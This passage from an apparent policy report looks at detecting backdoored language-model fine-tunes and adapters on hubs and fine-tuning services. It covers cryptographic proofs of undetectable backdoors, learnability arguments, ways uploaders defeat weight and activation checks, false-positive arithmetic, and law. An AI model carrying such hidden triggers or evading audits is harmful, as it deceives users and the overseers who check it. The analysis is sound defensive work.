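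| Behavioural test | The ability to send the suspect prompts; training data helps a lot | Harmful behaviour itself, and how often it occurs | Triggers nobody tries; models that recognise the test | From 330 harmful requests to long investigations by an agent, repeated for each suspect |

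## What if the author of a fine-tune tries to disguise it?

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from models whose makers weren't trying to fool the detector. Whether those rates apply to a maker who is trying depends mainly on what that maker controls.

### Who controls the weights

When a company fine-tunes models for its customers, the customer supplies training examples and perhaps a few settings. The company chooses the base model, draws the random starting values, runs the training and stores the result. The customer can therefore plant a backdoor only through the examples. They can't choose which layers to change, reorder the model's hidden units or edit the weights afterwards. If the company keeps the weights to itself, the customer can't run a detector on them either.

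On a public hub such as Hugging Face, the uploader controls the final weights. They can use any training method, edit the weights by hand, misdescribe the recipe and run every published detector before uploading. In experiments by Khilar and by Petrowitsch and colleagues, authors who anticipated a weight-based or activation-based check defeated it, sometimes without weakening the hidden behaviour.

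The same detector can be defensible in a fine-tuning service but weak on a hub. Lelle's norm statistic, for example, perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters for one small model, but only when they all had the same rank and training settings. A service sets these itself and can train clean reference fine-tunes to match, whereas a hub has to rely on what the uploader reports, and the uploader can also change the norms directly.

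Customers of a fine-tuning service can still disguise the purpose of their training data, as in the cipher attacks that Shenoy and colleagues reproduced, but this doesn't give them direct control over the delta. The service's advantage is smaller when the base model is open-weight, because customers can test a disguise on their own hardware first.

### Backdoors that no auditor can detect

The strongest reason to doubt any detector comes from cryptography. The 2022 proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues concern classifiers, and the backdoor in them is a secret key rather than a trigger phrase. Whoever has the key can alter any input slightly and get the answer they want. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who then sells applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell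 the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. (An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

If the auditor can only query the model, the proof that a backdoor can be hidden covers every classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The auditor then cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. If the auditor has all the weights, the proofs cover only two simple random-feature classifiers.

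*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* later gave a method that works with any training procedure, provided that the trainer then obfuscates the model, rewriting it so that its workings are unreadable but its outputs stay the same. The extension to language models also assumes a way of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that backdoors in deep networks can be undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power.

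| Result | Networks covered | Auditor it defeats | Assumption | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, queries only | Any classifier | Efficient, without the weights | Secure digital signatures exist | The finished model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | Random Fourier features; one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Efficient, with the weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard (Fourier); finding a planted clique in a random graph is hard (ReLU) | The random numbers used in training |
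| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Any neural network, once obfuscated | Efficient, with the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | The model before obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer | Any, with the weights | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's value | The first layer's random numbers |

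The last result assumes that the first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and never changes in training. It also assumes that the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range. The key is a pattern that its owner can add to any input, changing the input greatly while barely changing the network's output.

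Even unlimited computing power wouldn't show whether someone planted such a pattern. An exhaustive search would find one, but honestly trained networks of this kind contain them too. The attacker's advantage is knowing a pattern that nobody else can find in a reasonable time.

The guarantee depends on how strongly the first layer compresses its input. If it turns n input numbers into m, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, the distance is 0.032. An auditor who sees one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, could then guess correctly at most 51.6 percent of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues used n = 784 and m = 256 in their demonstration on small pictures of clothing, which gives a distance of 0.57 and would allow the auditor to be right up to 79 percent of the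 time. They leave a precise estimate for real settings to future work.

Bogdanov and colleagues report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in the earlier Fourier-feature backdoor. Without the key, anyone can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier at least as well as inputs made with it. An undetectable backdoor may therefore give its owner no special power.

None of these theorems covers the delta of an ordinary fine-tuned language model. A fine-tune of Llama starts from trained layers, and replacing one of them with a random matrix would produce a very large delta. The obfuscation result compares a backdoored model with honest models that are also obfuscated, so an obfuscated upload would stand out on a hub where nobody else obfuscates. The closest result, by Choudhary and colleagues (2026), covers pretrained image classifiers, according to Bogdanov and colleagues.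 So the theorems rule out a detector that works on every possible model, but they don't show that poisoned fine-tunes are undetectable.

An auditor who can't recognise a backdoored model might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and changes the function's answer on that trigger and very few other inputs. The defender gets a function and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. An efficient defender can win if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. But no efficient defender can win for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, under cryptographic assumptions similar to those for obfuscation. The trigger has to be random because the attacker's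 task would be too easy if they could choose it.

### Why poisoned data may be different

Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* also argues from learnability, in this case the learnability of the trigger rule, which determines whether an input sets off the backdoor. Suppose an attacker trains a model on 10,000 examples labelled according to the rule, and the model then misbehaves on nearly all triggered inputs and few others. Anyone else with 10,000 such examples could run the same training and get a model that follows the rule about as accurately. The training procedure is therefore an algorithm for learning the rule, so it could not have installed a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

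Adding a secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the prompt, the defender can read it. If it isn't, it can reach the model only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. The hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models told new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy under the easy rule, and the defender's models, trained on labelled lists, reached 85 to 93 percent. Under the hard rule, both sides' models were about 50 percent accurate, no better than chance. The attacker's models were 82 to 87 percent accurate on their training data, so they had memorised much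 of it without learning the rule. The defender also nearly matched the attacker on three published backdoors whose triggers depend on sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice.

This result is limited because the defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor with a suspicious upload usually doesn't have. Kaneko acknowledges that getting them is a separate problem, and tested one way of doing so on backdoors that need several secret strings in the same prompt. Kaneko ran an existing search method on the backdoored model to find likely triggers, then used the model's responses to label them. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the search the malicious reply, "I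 HATE YOU", as its target, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

The argument also has little bearing on reading weights, because the defender in the proof reruns the training on labelled examples and never needs the suspect's delta. Khilar describes the recovery of trigger words from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. This somewhat overstates the connection, since Khilar's method had no labelled triggers and the theorem doesn't predict that recovery would work without them.

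### Do the two results conflict?

They don't, because they assume attackers with different powers. Kaneko's attacker can influence the model only through the labels of the training examples, while the attackers in the undetectability theorems control the random numbers or the model itself. Kaneko checks that this boundary between the two kinds of attacker is consistent. If labelled examples were enough to produce the specially chosen random numbers in the Goldwasser proofs, the whole procedure would efficiently learn a rule that the proofs assume nobody can learn efficiently.

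Another difference is that Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule from examples, while the other results are about detecting that a backdoor exists. A backdoor could be hard to detect even if its trigger rule is easy to reconstruct. For example, if the trigger is a random 20-character password, an auditor who has seen a few triggered prompts can identify it immediately, but the theorem doesn't help an auditor who hasn't seen any.

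Kaneko's assumptions are therefore closer to a fine-tuning service, and those of the undetectability theorems are closer to a hub. The match with a service isn't exact, because Kaneko's theorem requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is later tested, which excludes inputs optimised with knowledge of the secret. A paying customer can submit any inputs. Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack has used this freedom to make a trigger rule cryptographically hard to learn, but the theorem doesn't rule out such an attack.

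### What a defender can do

Canonical forms help against disguises that rewrite the weights without changing what the model computes. They are easy to compute for LoRA adapters but harder for full models, whose hidden units are interchangeable. A hub could avoid much of this work by accepting only adapters and attaching them to its own copy of the base model, since a low-rank adapter can't rearrange thousands of hidden units. But this would exclude full fine-tunes, and canonical forms don't help if the author has trained the model itself to look normal.

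Using several different kinds of checks makes the author's task harder, since no single method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested resisted both kinds of disguise they tried. But an author can prepare for both kinds, and more checks also mean more false alarms. Two checks that each flag 5 percent of harmless models could together flag up to 10 percent. Khilar recommends deciding in advance which matrices a weight check will read. If the choice depends on the size of the suspect model's weight changes, the author can influence it.

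It may be possible to remove a backdoor even when it can't be detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper's methods don't need the weights, but they require the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure. According to Christiano and colleagues, the cases covered include functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, which are very different from the tasks people give a language model. Training the suspect model a little more on clean data is simpler but unreliable. When Khilar gave 17 backdoored models one pass of clean training, the backdoors still worked 99 percent of the time on average.

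A trusted training pipeline goes further, because it prevents the author from setting the weights directly. A hub could ask for the data and settings and train the model itself. For a small adapter this may take less than an hour on one graphics processor, but many publishers can't or won't share their data. Alternatively, the author could train the model and supply a mathematical proof that they followed the stated procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, for example by having the verifier supply them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Neither approach protects against poisoned data, since training that follows the stated procedure will still install a backdoor if the examples teach it.

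A training record that names the base model, data, code and settings lets an auditor subtract the right base and choose suitable clean references, which removes two common causes of error. But a dishonest author can falsify the record, so it is much more useful when someone can rerun all or part of the training and compare the results.

A digital signature on the model file shows which key holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that their planted pattern could serve a similar purpose for the networks they study. The trainer would reveal the pattern to prove that they trained the model, and anyone could check it by running the model on two inputs. Neither kind of proof shows that the model is safe, because whoever signed or trained it may have planted a backdoor. A signature is more useful after someone finds a backdoor, because a host can then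 look for everything else signed with the same key.

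## What could a hosting service or a regulator do with a weight-only flag?

Harmful uploads to a public hub are probably rare, so even a detector with a low false positive rate will flag mostly harmless models. A flag can still help a host decide which models to test first, but it is weak grounds for removing a model and even weaker grounds for punishing its publisher.

### What hubs hold and what they scan for

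*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Only some of these are adapters. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) put the number of LoRA adapters at hundreds of thousands in February. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most common starting point, with 151,448 derivatives and about 200 new ones a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. NVIDIA agreed in September to buy Hugging Face and keep it open, as Huang announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Other hubs are smaller. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites a count of 68,736 models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, when Hugging Face had about 1.7 million.

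A host can't assume that an adapter was made for the base model its name suggests. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports an audit of 80 adapters from Hugging Face, 40 drawn at random from the search results for each of two families of base models. Only 6 passed. Of those that loaded, 66 percent were made for a different base from the one in the search (sometimes just another version of it), and another 18 percent had weight changes close to zero. A host can compute an adapter's delta, BA, without knowing the base, but has to know the base to choose the right detector and clean reference fine-tunes. Adapters for the same base also vary. The 958 usable ones that Liu and colleagues collected for Llama 3.1 8B had many different ranks and changed different matrices, so a detector trained on one configuration would suit only some of them.

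Hugging Face already scans every file each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. If a file looks unsafe, the site warns users and advises the owner to remove it. The security company JFrog also checks model files for malicious code, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls Hugging Face the only major hub with built-in scanners. These scans check for dangerous files and code but don't test what a model has learned to do.

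Weight audits would not replace these scans. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. Two of the models had a Windows program hidden after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that model-loading software does not read. Their publisher later changed the chat template, a small program that prepares each conversation for the model, so that the model would ask users to run the command that unpacked the hidden program. None of this changed the weights, so the delta would not have shown the attack. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports another November case, in which a malicious "model" had no weights and drew no warning from the hub.

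A regulator can usually compute deltas from a public hub without asking anybody, because anyone can download both the adapter and its base. To examine private fine-tunes, it needs the cooperation of the company that runs the fine-tuning, or a legal power. A company that fine-tunes its own closed model, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4 according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), keeps both sets of weights. If a managed LoRA service, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker (mentioned in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026), uses an open-weight base, anyone can get the base, but the service and the customer may be the only ones with the adapter.

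### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a hub has 1,000,000 adapters that its detector can handle, and 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000, are harmful. This share is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real one for published adapters. Suppose also that the detector catches 97 percent of harmful adapters and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, close to the rates that the first detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues achieved on 100 test adapters. The detector would catch 970 harmful adapters and miss 30. It would also flag 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless adapters, so only 970 of its 20,950 flags, or 4.6 percent, would be correct.

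The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the assumed share of adapters that are harmful. If 1 percent of adapters were harmful, 33 percent of flags would be right, but if only 0.01 percent were harmful, that would fall to 0.5 percent. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, a rate of about one in 650,000, but that scan was for hidden malware and poisoned templates, so it is weak evidence of how many adapters have learned harmful behaviour.

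For half the flags to be right when 0.1 percent of adapters are harmful, false alarms would have to fall from 19,980 to 970. That requires a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent, one-twentieth of the original rate. A host could also use a stricter threshold, though it would miss more harmful adapters. If the detector caught only 300 of the 1,000 harmful adapters but flagged only 300 harmless ones, half its flags would be right.

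Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 clean fine-tunes with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. The revised detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 50 clean adapters per model family. A detector that wrongly flags 6 percent of clean adapters would also raise no false alarms in a test of 50 about one time in 20. The 50 adapters were also trained on four of the eight datasets used to train the detector, with new random seeds, so they provide little evidence about adapters that strangers trained on other data.

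### Adding a second check

A host can reduce false alarms by running only the flagged adapters and testing how they behave. In experiments by Egler and colleagues, an agent using a standard set of 330 harmful requests caught 19.4 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false positive rate. The table applies these rates to the million adapters, assuming that the behavioral test works as well on flagged adapters as it did in the experiments.

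| Screening method | Adapters run | Harmful adapters found | Harmless adapters flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0 | 970 | 19,980 | 4.6% |
| Harmful requests to every adapter | 1,000,000 | 194 | 9,990 | 1.9% |
| Weights, then harmful requests to flagged adapters | 20,950 | 188 | 200 | 48.5% |

Testing every adapter would require 330 million answers, while testing only the flagged ones would require about 7 million and find nearly as many harmful adapters. This is a good reason to use a weight-only check even if most of its flags are wrong. One machine could check the weights of a million adapters in 12 days, at one second per adapter.

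The precision of 48.5 percent would be lower if the two checks often made the same mistakes. For example, a moderation adapter trained on extremist writing might fail both. If 5 percent of the harmless adapters flagged by the first check also failed the second, instead of 1 percent, there would be 999 false alarms and precision would fall to 16 percent.

Passing the second check is weak evidence that a flagged adapter is safe. It lowers the chance that the adapter is harmful only from 4.6 to 3.8 percent, because 782 of the 970 harmful adapters that the weight check caught would pass. These probably include many backdoors whose triggers are not among the 330 requests. A fine-tuning company could do better because it has the training data. Egler and colleagues' agent caught 47.7 percent of attacks, again at 1 percent false positives, when it could read the data and adapt its requests. At that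 rate, the second check would find 463 of the 970 harmful adapters, and 70 percent of the adapters it flagged would be harmful.

*SilentCall* describes a two-stage check on tool calls, which are the commands an AI agent sends to other software. A small classifier flagged every malicious call but also 16.35 percent of harmless ones. When a language model reviewed the calls that the classifier rated critical, the false positive rate fell to 1.73 percent and no malicious call got through. The reviewer's input included the user's request, which helps show whether a command is justified. But all the malicious calls used the same command, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for other attacks. The reviewer processed 43 percent of all calls, which raised the average time per call from 4 to 520 milliseconds. This monitor needs no access to the model, so anyone who runs an agent can use it,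 whether or not the hub has checked the weights.

### What each use of a flag requires

| Use | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a review queue | Flagged models are harmful more often than others | Reviewers' time |
| Requiring more tests | The same, shown for this base model and type of adapter | Computing time, and perhaps work for the publisher |
| Delaying publication | A strong enough signal to justify a short wait, and a test that can be finished in that time | A harmless model appears late |
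| Removal | Harmful behaviour that another person can reproduce, or another clear breach of the rules | Users lose a harmless model and whatever they built on it |
| Legal penalty | Proof that a particular person broke a particular law | An innocent publisher is punished |

A weight-only flag is already good enough for deciding which adapters to review first. In the example, a flagged adapter is 46 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. The number of flags could also be manageable. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's mid-year report, gives a rise from 2.43 to 2.96 million repositories over about seven months, or roughly 2,500 a day. If all of these were models the detector could handle, a 2 percent false positive rate would produce about 50 false alarms a day.

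Reviewers could start with the most downloaded models, because 1.5 percent of repositories account for 99.2 percent of downloads. If flagged adapters follow the same pattern, the 314 most popular of the 20,950 would account for nearly all their downloads. But a malicious model can do harm before it becomes popular. The five malicious repositories that Düzgün found averaged fewer than 500 downloads, so reviewers who went by popularity alone would probably have reached them too late. A host could reserve some review time for new uploads with high detector scores.

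When a flag leads to compulsory tests, a host should check which users are tested most often. Detectors can respond to unusual training methods or data, so people who fine-tune models for rare languages or try new kinds of adapter might be flagged repeatedly. A host could measure this by comparing false positive rates across languages, adapter ranks and training methods. It could also run the tests itself, so that hobbyists don't have to pay for tests triggered by false positives.

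A host could justify holding a flagged adapter for a few hours if it used that time to run the behavioural tests, then published the adapter unless they found a problem. Holding it until the publisher proves it is harmless would be much harder to justify, since nobody can test every possible trigger. The host would also have to repeat its checks whenever the weights or other files change, because the publisher of the two trojan models uploaded them first and switched on the attack days later.

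Removing every flagged adapter would take down about 21 harmless ones for each harmful one. A host should therefore confirm the harmful behaviour before removing an adapter, for example by recording a prompt and a harmful answer that someone else can reproduce. Even a justified removal may not stop a model from spreading. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users copied models to Hugging Face after Civitai, another hub, decided to ban them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that after Hugging Face disabled the five repositories from November, a copy of one was still available on Ollama.

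A hub could use weights to detect copies by comparing each new adapter with those that it or other hubs have already removed. It should compare the products BA, because a publisher can easily change the stored factors without changing their product. A match would be much stronger evidence than a statistical flag, because someone has already confirmed what that delta does on the same base. A publisher could avoid an exact match by training the adapter further, so the hub would also need to look for near matches.

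A legal penalty requires evidence that the weights can't provide. The publisher may have trained on data that someone else poisoned, or passed on someone else's adapter without knowing about the backdoor. Even a confirmed trigger doesn't show who planted it or whether they meant to. An investigator would need training records, messages or account data to establish that, and a weight-only flag could at most be a reason to investigate.

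### Errors, explanations and appeals

Hugging Face displays its malware scan results publicly. Doing the same with weight-only flags would be unfair, because in the example more than 95 percent of the warnings would be on harmless models. Users would also learn to ignore them. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, has complained that the hub's existing scanners produce many false alarms. A badge for models that pass a weight audit could be worse, since an attacker who has tested an adapter against the detector could use the badge to win trust.

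The publisher of a flagged model needs an explanation it can check. Even if true, "the singular values of the value matrix are unusually concentrated" doesn't help a publisher work out what is wrong or how to respond. A suspected trigger word is more useful, and a prompt that produces a harmful answer is better still, because the publisher can run it. Explaining which statistics led to the flag would also help attackers avoid it. A host could keep the threshold secret but disclose the behaviour it found, which is another reason to confirm a flag before acting on it.

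An appeal could also give the host new evidence. A publisher who wants an adapter restored has a reason to share the training data and settings, which the host could use to repeat the training and compare the deltas. *SilentCall* similarly describes its comparison with a clean twin as feasible for hubs but not for ordinary users. A close match would show that the publisher had supplied the real data and settings, and the host could then inspect the data for poison. A poor match is harder to interpret, because repeating the training with the same data and settings but a different random seed also produces a different delta.

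Current appeals procedures are fairly loose. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, publishers can complain about Hugging Face's decisions by email, and the company can restrict machine-learning content case by case under a clause that sets out no criteria, process or notice. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. A hosting service covered by the Act must give reasons when it removes a user's content and disclose whether it found the content by automated means. Platforms above a certain size must also handle complaints, and can't leave those decisions entirely to software. A hub that removed adapters based only on a detector's score would therefore still have to explain the removals to publishers in the EU.

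### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the base models people usually fine-tune. Most people who fine-tune one don't become providers. The Act doesn't specify how much modification creates a new model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, so the European Commission issued guidelines. Under these guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission assumes when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could read the Act differently.

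If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, according to Freshfields. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is about 1/70,000 of the lower threshold. Backdoors need little data, and in the *SilentCall* experiments about 1,000 poisoned conversations were often enough. The people most likely to upload a backdoored adapter would therefore almost never have a provider's duties under the compute test.

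Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that even a modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification. Under the guidelines, fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model, so the provider's existing duties continue to apply.

The Commission can investigate providers. Article 91 of the Act lets it request their documentation and other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. For this it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights, but "other technical means" might cover them. A regulator with the weights of both a closed model and its fine-tune could compute the delta. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw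 or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers. These articles don't give it similar powers over a hobbyist who uploads a small adapter, although it can download a public adapter like anyone else.

The Act also mentions weights when it exempts open-source models with public weights from some documentation duties, and its introductory text mentions fine-tuning. It does not require providers, modifiers or hubs to audit weight deltas.

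Two California bills also address weights or fine-tuning. SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning when determining which developers it covers. It also requires the largest of them to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have extended some duties to fine-tuned copies of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Neither bill requires anyone to compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model.
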